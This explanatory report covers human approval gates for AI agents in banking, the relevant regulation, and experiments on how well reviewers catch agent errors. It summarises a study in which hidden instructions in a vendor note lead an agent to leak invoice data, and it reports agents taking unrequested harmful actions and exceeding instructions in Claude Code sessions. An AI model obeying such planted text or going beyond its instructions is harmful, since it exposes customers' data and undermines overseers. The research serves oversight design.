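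There is little evidence so far that customers' agents have caused losses. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, no confirmed report described a customer losing money through the behaviour that alarmed the banks. Morgan Stanley also blocked outside agents, though it had seen no rogue agents on its systems. Schwab stops 10 to 20 attempts a week, which is a small number for a large broker, but it can count only the agents it recognises.

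### The banks' interest in deposits

The restrictions also protect a cheap source of money for banks. American checking accounts pay about 0.1 percent interest on average, and the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that agents could automatically move households' idle cash to accounts that pay 3.3 to 5 percent. A customer with $10,000 would then earn at least $330 a year instead of about $10.

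JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3 percent on them would cost the banks $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined annual earnings, according to The Paypers. Requiring human approval would slow these transfers even if every one were safe and in the customer's interest, because many people would not bother to approve a transfer every week.

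Security and profit both give banks a reason to restrict outside agents, so the restrictions alone can't show how much each motive counts. How banks treat their own tools will be a better clue. JPMorgan, for example, is building Smart Cash, a service that moves customers' cash for them. If the bank lets Smart Cash transfer money under a standing instruction but requires approval for each transfer an equally secure outside agent makes, the difference will be hard to justify on safety grounds.

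People with no deposits to protect also support the safety argument. The Straits Times' *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* reports that Chia Der Jiun, the managing director of MAS, advised consumers on 19 November not to give agents their login details. He said that a bank cannot tell whether an agent has the customer's full authority or is following its instructions. Singapore's three local banks do not yet admit outside agents, according to The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?*.

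### Signing the instructions in advance

Payment companies are working on ways for customers to approve a set of conditions beforehand and sign them digitally, because a customer who has to approve every payment may see little point in having an agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol calls this signed record a mandate. Verifiable Intent, a specification that Mastercard developed with Google, also creates a tamper-resistant record of what the customer authorised.

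The details differ, but for a payment to Westbrook Timber the process would run roughly as follows:

1. On Monday the furniture maker reads and signs an instruction: pay Westbrook Timber's invoice, up to £2,000, by Thursday. The agent does not hold the key that produces the signature.

2. The agent prepares the payment and attaches the signed instruction.

3. The bank checks that the signature is genuine, that the payee, amount and date fit the conditions, and that nobody has used the instruction before.

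4. If everything fits, the bank can pay without asking the customer again. If anything does not, it refuses or asks for a new approval.

This would stop the payment with the misplaced decimal point, because £18,500 is far above £2,000. But if the owner had signed a broader instruction to pay all of this week's invoices, up to £20,000 each, the wrong payment would meet the conditions and the bank would have a genuine signature for it. Narrow conditions give more protection, but the customer has to know more about each payment before signing, which is part of the work the agent was meant to take over.

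A signed instruction needs a cumulative limit, as the bank's own thresholds do. The customer should also be able to cancel the instruction, for example after a dispute with the supplier.

The signature proves that the customer accepted the conditions and that nobody has changed them since. However, experts interviewed for The Straits Times' *Pay for goods or bills with an AI agent?* worry that people may not understand what they authorise, and that an agent with unclear instructions may buy too many items or pay the wrong merchant.

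Signed conditions could still settle some disputes more fairly than the new American terms. A bank could hold the customer responsible for payments that meet the conditions and bear the loss itself on any others it lets through. JPMorgan's clause instead treats everything the agent does as authorised.

The bank can also keep its own gate. SAFR's controls repository includes customers' mandates alongside the bank's rules, so a payment could meet the furniture maker's conditions and still go to an Aldermoor reviewer because the payee is new. The customer knows whether the firm ordered any timber, but the reviewer may know that other customers have reported the payee's account for fraud.

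Most of this is still in trials or announcements. In March 2026 an agent booked and paid for a ride to Singapore's Changi Airport. Mastercard (2026) called this its first live agentic transaction there, carried out with the banks DBS and UOB, but it was a single purchase rather than a service open to the public. FF News reports that DBS has also announced a pilot with Visa in which agents make payments with the consumer's consent. In November AXS, a Singapore payments company, said it was working with Mastercard and Visa to let agents pay household bills, but gave no launch date.

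MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol through which a bank would learn who an agent is, whom it represents, what it may do and how reliable it is. It also plans a controlled trial in which agents would manage companies' cash by monitoring balances and upcoming bills and deciding when to move money. Each company would set its agent's mandate, and the bank would set the controls and decide the terms on which to accept each instruction.

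## What do regulators and the law require?

Regulators mostly let banks decide which of an agent's actions should wait for a person. Binding law sets more requirements for decisions that affect individuals, especially loan decisions, than for payments.

### The Financial Stability Board's final practices

The Financial Stability Board published its final sound practices for AI on 15 October 2026. The 12 practices are non-binding guidance, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes them as a toolkit that firms can tailor to their own risks.

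The main advice on gates is to use risk-based approval triggers. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a firm should define the specific conditions that require approval based on the risks of each application. An agent that pays suppliers would therefore need different triggers from one that answers questions about branch opening hours.

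The Financial Stability Board's June draft linked human oversight to the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. It also advised firms to require approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's assigned scope. The October text goes further on agents. According to CNA, it calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and drops the phrase "synthetic employees".

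The draft was more specific about payments, listing dual authorisation above an unspecified value. It also advised firms to investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, which it called rubber-stamping. CNA, PYMNTS and InfoCom mention neither point in their accounts of the final text, so a bank should check the October wording before citing the June draft as current advice.

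The draft also called for reviewers to have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Many banks will find incentive the hardest to provide, because targets such as cases cleared per hour reward quick approval. The draft suggested performance measures that reward the quality of decisions instead.

Approving each action has limits when there are many agents. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* notes that, according to the draft, an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them. For highly autonomous systems, the draft favours "human-in-command", in which people set an agent's boundaries and decide how much freedom it has. A bank can combine this with a gate. For example, Aldermoor's head of payments might let the agent pay familiar suppliers up to £10,000, while a reviewer still handles the £18,500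 payment that falls outside those limits.

Banks' trade bodies worry that this sort of advice will become rules. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) told the Financial Stability Board (FSB) that supervisors should not turn the FSB's practices and case studies into prescriptive requirements. The worry is realistic, because the law firm Skadden, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expects the practices to influence supervisors even though they create no new standard.

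The industry is right to oppose fixed amounts, because a regulator that required every bank to review payments above £10,000 would ignore differences in banks' error rates, catch rates and how much money they can recover. But a bank that chooses its own triggers can choose them to suit its staffing, as U.S. Bank did with its alert caps. A rule could avoid both problems by letting each bank set its threshold but requiring evidence for it, such as the number of errors found in a sample of payments below the threshold.

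### Singapore

MAS issued its final Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They set out what supervisors expect of every financial institution. A breach is not an offence, but MAS can take it into account when it assesses a bank.

Banks should meet the governance and risk assessment expectations in the Monetary Authority of Singapore's AI risk management guidelines from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* places human oversight among the expectations due by the 2028 date.

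The draft guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) apply to all forms of AI, and the announcement of the draft, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), explicitly names agents. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents it would find useful. A bank that installs a payment agent now therefore has to design its oversight gate from general principles, and may have to change it later.

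Those principles distinguish between uses. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that basic policies are enough for low-impact work such as proofreading emails, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter controls. The risk assessment has to consider how much autonomy the system has and what would happen if it performed badly. A bank also remains accountable for AI it buys, so it can't excuse a badly chosen threshold by saying the vendor set it.

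IMDA published Singapore's national framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The framework covers every industry and is voluntary, like SAFR. It gives more practical advice on gates than the MAS guidelines do.

### The EU's AI Act and credit scoring

The European Union's AI Act is binding law and places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The high-risk list includes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness or gives them a credit score. It excludes AI for detecting financial fraud and doesn't include ordinary payments. The credit-scoring entry covers only natural persons, so it doesn't apply to a score for a limited company.

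Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is working abnormally;
- stay aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system.

Article 26 also requires a bank that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

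None of this requires a loan officer to approve every decision. A lender could let its system decide routine applications while trained staff monitor the results and step in where needed. The Act has a rule much like maker-checker, but it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera against a database, and not to credit. Under that rule, at least two people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it.

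The EU has postponed the start of the duties for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a lender's binding duties on human review come mainly from data protection and consumer credit law.

### When does a signature make a decision human?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

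Article 22 allows such decisions in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the first and third cases, the person can still ask for someone to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. This review is an appeal rather than a gate because it comes after the refusal. A lender with a valid exception and a working appeal can therefore satisfy this part of Article 22 without a gate.

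Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender could argue that it doesn't apply when an employee signs each refusal. Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, Article 22 still covers the decision if the employee routinely applies the machine's output without influencing it. For a decision to fall outside Article 22, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and it must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the result and who considers all the relevant data.

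In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning outside banking. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and argued that staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the human role was not much more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled directly on credit scoring in the SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells these scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but said the details were a trade secret. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

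The court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores.

The court reasoned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, and the bank might be unable to provide one.

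The SCHUFA judgment makes a loan officer's signature on a refusal less useful as a defence, because the credit agency may already have made the legally important decision. An AI vendor whose agent sends banks a verdict on each applicant could be in the same position as the credit agency, though the court did not consider AI agents. The court also did not settle how heavily a bank must rely on a score before it draws "strongly" on it.

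Approval rates alone don't show whether human involvement is meaningful. Suppose an Aldermoor loan officer receives 2,000 recommended refusals in a year and overturns three. She may have made 2,000 real decisions if the agent is very accurate and she reads every file, but she has probably made very few if she spends eight seconds on each and sees only a score. A bank that wants to show meaningful involvement therefore needs records of what its reviewers opened, how long they spent and why they disagreed, as well as proof that they were allowed to disagree.

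Part of this argument no longer arises under EU consumer credit law. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee also took part. The consumer can demand a clear explanation, give their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

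### The United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new rules that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person, such as predicting whether they will repay.

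The Act made automated decisions easier to use, because most no longer need one of the three exceptions in the EU's Article 22. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or trade union membership. A lender could fall under these limits unexpectedly, because an agent that reads an applicant's bank statements may see payments to a clinic, a church or a union.

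For any significant automated decision, the organisation must tell the person about it, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. UK law therefore relies even more than EU law on appeals after the decision. UK courts may take SCHUFA into account but are not bound by it, because it came after Brexit.

In AI guidance that predates the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available data and have real authority to go against it. These are sensible signs of meaningful involvement under the new test too, but a court could interpret the new wording differently.

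On 19 October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice instead of new AI rules. The examples create no new requirements, and the FCA says it will update them as the technology changes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports 20 short case studies and lists clearly defined human oversight and escalation triggers among the features of firms that use AI responsibly.

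The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that several firms had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance, so when a risk appeared, staff had no clear route for escalating it or challenging a decision. Adding the controls later left gaps in accountability. A bank that deploys an agent before designing its oversight gate could easily run into the same problems.

The rules behind these examples are binding, though the examples themselves are only illustrations. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and senior managers must take reasonable steps to control the areas they run. The FCA could therefore act against a bank with a useless gate even without a specific rule on gates.

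### The United States

In April 2026 the three main federal bank supervisors (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from models that are wrong or misused. The new guidance is not binding. It covers conventional statistical and machine-learning models but explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing.

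As a result, the guidance covers only part of some systems. Suppose an American bank's agent collects an applicant's documents, runs a conventional credit-scoring model and recommends a refusal. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent, even if the agent entered the wrong income before running the model. The bank's general duty to operate safely still applies to the whole process, but the supervisors' main text on models doesn't cover when the agent should stop for a person.

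Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally notify a consumer of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The Act does not require a person to make or review the decision. A lender can therefore use software alone to refuse a loan, as long as it can explain why and does not discriminate unlawfully.

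### A refused loan and an £18,500 payment

Suppose Ms Hale, who owns the furniture company, applies to Aldermoor for a £12,000 personal loan. An agent reads her bank statements, buys a score from a credit agency and recommends refusal. A loan officer sees the score and the recommendation, and confirms the refusal after eight seconds. The table compares her case with the company's £18,500 payment to Westbrook Timber, assuming that each set of rules applies to Aldermoor.

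| Rules | Status | Ms Hale's loan | The £18,500 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board, final practices | Guidance | Approval triggers based on risk | Approval triggers based on risk |
| MAS guidelines | Guidance; human oversight by 7 October 2028 | Stricter controls, because it is a credit decision | Controls in proportion to the risk |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | Probably an automated decision, so the bank needs an exception | Unlikely to apply |
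| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Binding through national law | Human review on request | Does not apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Staff must be able to override the system | Does not apply |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Binding | Probably an automated decision, so she can ask for human intervention | Unlikely to apply |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Binding | Specific reasons, but no human review | Does not apply |
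| US model-risk guidance | Guidance | Covers the scoring model, not the agent | Does not cover the agent |

Under UK law, the officer's eight-second confirmation probably doesn't count as meaningful involvement. Aldermoor must therefore treat the refusal as automated and offer Ms Hale the safeguards for automated decisions, though the lack of meaningful involvement doesn't by itself make the refusal unlawful. If the bank has recorded the decision as a human one, it may never tell her that she can ask for a review, which would leave her worse off than if the refusal had been openly automated.

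The officer could have made a real decision with a few more minutes and more information. Suppose the score was low because the agency had linked Ms Hale to a previous tenant's unpaid debt. An officer who opened the credit file could notice the different name, ask the agency to correct the record, and then approve the loan. The officer would need access to the file, the authority to depart from the score, and a workload that left time to use both.

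The payment is different because data protection law protects individuals, not companies. Even if Ms Hale traded under her own name, paying a supplier at her request is hardly a decision about her. So none of the binding rules in the table requires Aldermoor's £10,000 gate, which comes from its own policy and is supported by guidance.

Payment law matters if the gate fails. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it, and a bank must normally refund an unauthorised one. The furniture maker asked the agent to pay the invoices due that week, including one for £1,850 of timber, so it can argue that it never consented to pay £18,500. The bank might reply that the customer had agreed to let the agent fill in the amounts. The contract should settle this in advance, because approval by the bank's reviewer cannot replace the customer's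 consent.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

All these rules assume that a competent person with enough authority can correct a machine. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that this assumption is often false and that the rules can therefore do harm. He examined 41 policies on the use of algorithms by public bodies, not banks. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others called for "meaningful" human input.

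He cites research suggesting that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms as these policies require, because they struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is and to tell when they should override it. He then argues that these policies make flawed systems look safe. An agency can adopt an algorithm it would otherwise struggle to defend, because a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of those who bought or built the system.

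Green proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. For a bank, the nearest equivalent would be to show a supervisor, before relying on its reviewers, that they catch errors.

The second step depends on what would happen without the oversight rule. If a regulator would otherwise forbid the system, a weak gate does harm by allowing the system to run. If the bank would run the system anyway, a reviewer who catches one error in five is better than no reviewer, unless the bank drops another safeguard because it has one. Suppose a program that compares payments with invoices would stop 60 of every 100 wrong payments, and a reviewer would stop 30. A bank that skips the program because it already has a reviewer lets through 70 instead of 40.

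Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list several reasons to involve a person besides catching errors, including treating people with dignity, explaining decisions and making someone accountable. They want lawmakers to state which of these roles a person should serve, because each requires a different design. Ms Hale may reasonably value talking to someone who listens to her explanation, even if that person rarely changes a decision, but courtesy doesn't help the furniture maker if the reviewer approves the wrong amount.

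Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He proposes designing oversight around that possibility, for example through collective decisions, limited terms and outside scrutiny of the overseers. Laux and Green both want institutions to check the overseers, but they differ mainly in how much they expect from a well-designed human role.

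Green's argument applies more strongly to Ms Hale's loan than to the payment. A loan officer has to predict whether an applicant will repay over several years, and if the bank refuses the loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. A payments reviewer can open the invoice and see that the amount is £1,850. Green's objection still applies if the reviewer has no time to open the invoice. Neither Article 14 nor the UK's test of meaningful involvement requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors, a requirement that would expose this problem.

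## Do people catch errors when they approve an agent's actions?

A bank that wants to hold its reviewers to a minimum catch rate needs to know roughly what rate people can achieve. Experiments with AI agents give a rough estimate, though none took place in banking. The largest experiment involved coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. A bad command can delete a database or publish a password, so many coding agents show a permission prompt and wait for the developer to approve or refuse. This prompt is a human oversight gate, and a developer may see dozens a day.

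### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic changed the default for its coding agent, Claude Code, on most subscription plans. Under the new default, a classifier takes over most approvals from people, using an AI model to allow or block each proposed command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment that compares the classifier with people.

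A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have stopped 943, barely more than the classifier alone. Testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed, where a second check would have helped most.

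Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the late group may have contained more testers who never read them. Even the early rate was below the lowest rate for Turan's simulated reviewer, which started by catching everything and never fell below 20 percent.

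Anthropic does not list the commands used in the experiment or explain how it chose them. It calls the participants "professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in a chart caption, which Willison (2026) quotes on his software blog. If some of them could not read the commands well, the 13.6 percent figure partly reflects their expertise.

Anthropic also does not report how often the testers or the classifier refused safe commands in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Excessive blocking is unlikely to explain the result, because an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. However, it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the post warns against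 using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because an agent that stops less often gets more work done and is easier to sell. The testers also had little reason to be careful, since none of the code was theirs. They let through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier, but the gap appears smaller in real sessions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, less than three times the 2.4 percent for those with the classifier. This comparison is also imperfect, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

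The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can approve obviously dangerous actions most of the time when prompts are frequent and the stakes are low. The exact rate of 13.6 percent is specific to these testers and commands.

### Approval rate and catch rate

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. It suggests that many users approve them by reflex, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe.

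The approval rate cannot settle this. Let w be the share of proposed actions that are wrong, d the catch rate and f the share of correct actions that the reviewer refuses. Then

approval rate = 1 − (w × d) − ((1 − w) × f)

Very different reviewers can arrive at the same figure. Each of the three below has seen 1,000 payments and refused 30.

| Reviewer | Wrong payments received | Wrong payments refused | Correct payments refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
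|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| Ben | 30 | 3 | 27 | 97% | 10% |
| Carla | 300 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 10% |

Anna makes no errors. Ben refuses payments almost at random, and Carla refuses only wrong payments but approves 270 other wrong ones. If only one payment in 500 is wrong, as in the earlier examples, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8 percent. A manager who found that figure suspicious and demanded more refusals would mostly get refusals of correct payments.

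The approval rate does set a ceiling on the catch rate. Reviewers cannot have stopped more wrong payments than they refused in total, so

catch rate ≤ refusal rate / share of payments that are wrong

If a team refused 3 percent of the payments and a later comparison with the invoices shows that 10 percent of all the payments were wrong, the team caught at most 30 percent of the errors. The bank cannot calculate this maximum without the comparison.

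Claude Code's users approve plans less readily than permission prompts. Before a large job, the agent can describe what it intends to do, and users reject 39 percent of these plans. The same group of people will therefore push back on an agent, at least when it asks them about a whole job in plain words. The rejection rate is weaker evidence that they neglect the permission prompts, because a developer who prefers another approach may reject a sound plan. Neither figure measures how many bad proposals users accepted.

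Many users have also removed some of the gates. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against reading such behaviour as growing trust, because repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

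A bank could make the same mistake when it reviews its thresholds. If staff have approved every payment from an agent for six months, a manager may conclude that the agent has earned a higher limit, although the record would look the same if nobody had opened an invoice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly points out, in discussing how to classify agents, that if approval is a formality, an agent's real autonomy is higher than the level given in the bank's policy.

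### Errands, invoices and larger shares of bad proposals

People outside software did better in two smaller experiments, in which a much larger share of the proposals were bad.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering emails and booking an airport ride. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the participant had assigned, and seven went beyond them.

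One group of 34 participants had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 40 percent of the unrequested actions and caught the rest. They spent an average of eight seconds on each decision. Their answers varied greatly with the action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 12 let it add $12 of travel insurance, 12 let it read their recent bank transactions, and 11 let it buy a $25 lounge pass.

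Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, because a traveller might want insurance that she did not ask for. But a payments reviewer cannot choose to accept a different amount, such as £18,500 when the furniture maker owes £1,850.

Another 35 participants set standing rules for four kinds of action before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. These participants saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The groups are not strictly comparable, because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw and Yan recruited part of this group later. Still, the result counts against the idea that fewer prompts alone make people more careful.

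*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what reviewers need to see. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice rows into a file. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file has an ordinary name, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

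Eighty volunteers, in four groups of 20, each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. Each group used a different screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The same, with the exact values | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
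| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

The first three rows suggest that many people will use relevant evidence if it is on the screen. The effect of the last step is less certain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the combined statement reduced unsafe approvals by about eight percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a 20-point reduction to a four-point increase.

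Bank reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of errors than these participants did. Half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had good reason to be suspicious, and they refused up to one legitimate request in seven. If one payment in 500 were wrong, bank staff who refused correct payments at that rate would turn down about 70 of them for every wrong payment they received. Customers would quickly complain, and the reviewers would soon learn to approve more.

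### Confidence in wrong answers

Two studies of people who check an agent's finished work suggest that a bank cannot rely on reviewers to know when they are unsure and pass those cases to a colleague.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people with basic or better Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed the check. The instructions warned participants that a pass did not guarantee correct code.

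Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects for which the study has a result. They missed or failed to fix the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check, such as running the code again or asking the agent to look for mistakes. But the extra check usually could not have exposed the defect. In one task, for example, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

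Only 35 cases produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in five of these the participant did not understand what it meant. A payments reviewer can fail in the same way if she opens the invoice, sees £1,850.00, and reads it as the £18,500 she expects.

Participants who succeeded spent almost twice as long on the task, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. Part of the difference must be time spent repairing the code, so the figures do not show that five more minutes of inspection would have helped the others succeed. Skill mattered too. Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

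Seeing the agent fail made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

A clearer display did not solve the problem in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent searched the web to answer questions such as how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium.

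In the first study, participants used an existing display that listed the agent's steps. Ten of the 12 completed answers to the aquarium question were wrong. In six cases, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised the fewest wrong answers (39 percent) with a flowchart of the steps and the most (65 percent) with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, although each summary came with different questions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A payments agent can also follow a sensible procedure and still misplace a decimal point.

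In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the agent's full log and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this new display and four with the old one, and half of the answers were wrong. The new display cut the average time to recognise a wrong answer from 271 seconds to 230. Participants judged 77 percent of answers correctly with the new display and 73 percent with the old one, a difference of two verdicts out of 48.

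Participants caught no more errors with the new display, recognising 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each one. The published averages imply that those two verdicts came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. With the new display, participants' confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

The checklist's green ticks may have contributed to this. They reflected the agent's own account, so a requirement still got a tick when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. At Aldermoor, a green tick beside "amount matches invoice" would be worse than no tick if it came from the agent that had misread the invoice.

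### Why people miss the errors

The studies suggest that reviewers miss errors because the work is repetitive, errors are rare and reviewers lack useful evidence. A bank needs to distinguish between these causes, because rest breaks will not help a reviewer whose screen omits the information needed to spot an error.

Repetition could explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent among Anthropic's testers, although those who reached the later prompts may have differed from the rest. It cannot explain why the rate was only 17 percent near the start.

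People miss a target more often when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which participants searched images for a target. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of images did.

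Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect, which later studies also found in radiologists and airport security staff. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as difficult to reduce. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches with targets in 10 percent and 50 percent of trials, and attributes most misses of rare targets to attention drifting from the task.

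The agent experiments are consistent with this. Anthropic's testers each met one planted danger in a session and caught 13.6 percent of them. In Yan's study, where seven of 18 actions were bad, participants caught about 60 percent of the bad ones. In Hossain's, where half were bad, participants using the plainest screen caught 45 percent. The tasks and people differed too much for these results to test the effect. They still suggest caution about any catch rate from an experiment with many errors, since Aldermoor's wrong payments, at one in 500, are a fifth as common as the rarest targets in the original search experiment.

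A second approval may also help less when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people who label images of blood cells, notes that reviewers who all see few positive cases can make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 30 percent of wrong payments independently, 9 percent get past both. If they tend to miss the same payments, up to 30 percent can get past both, and the second review adds little.

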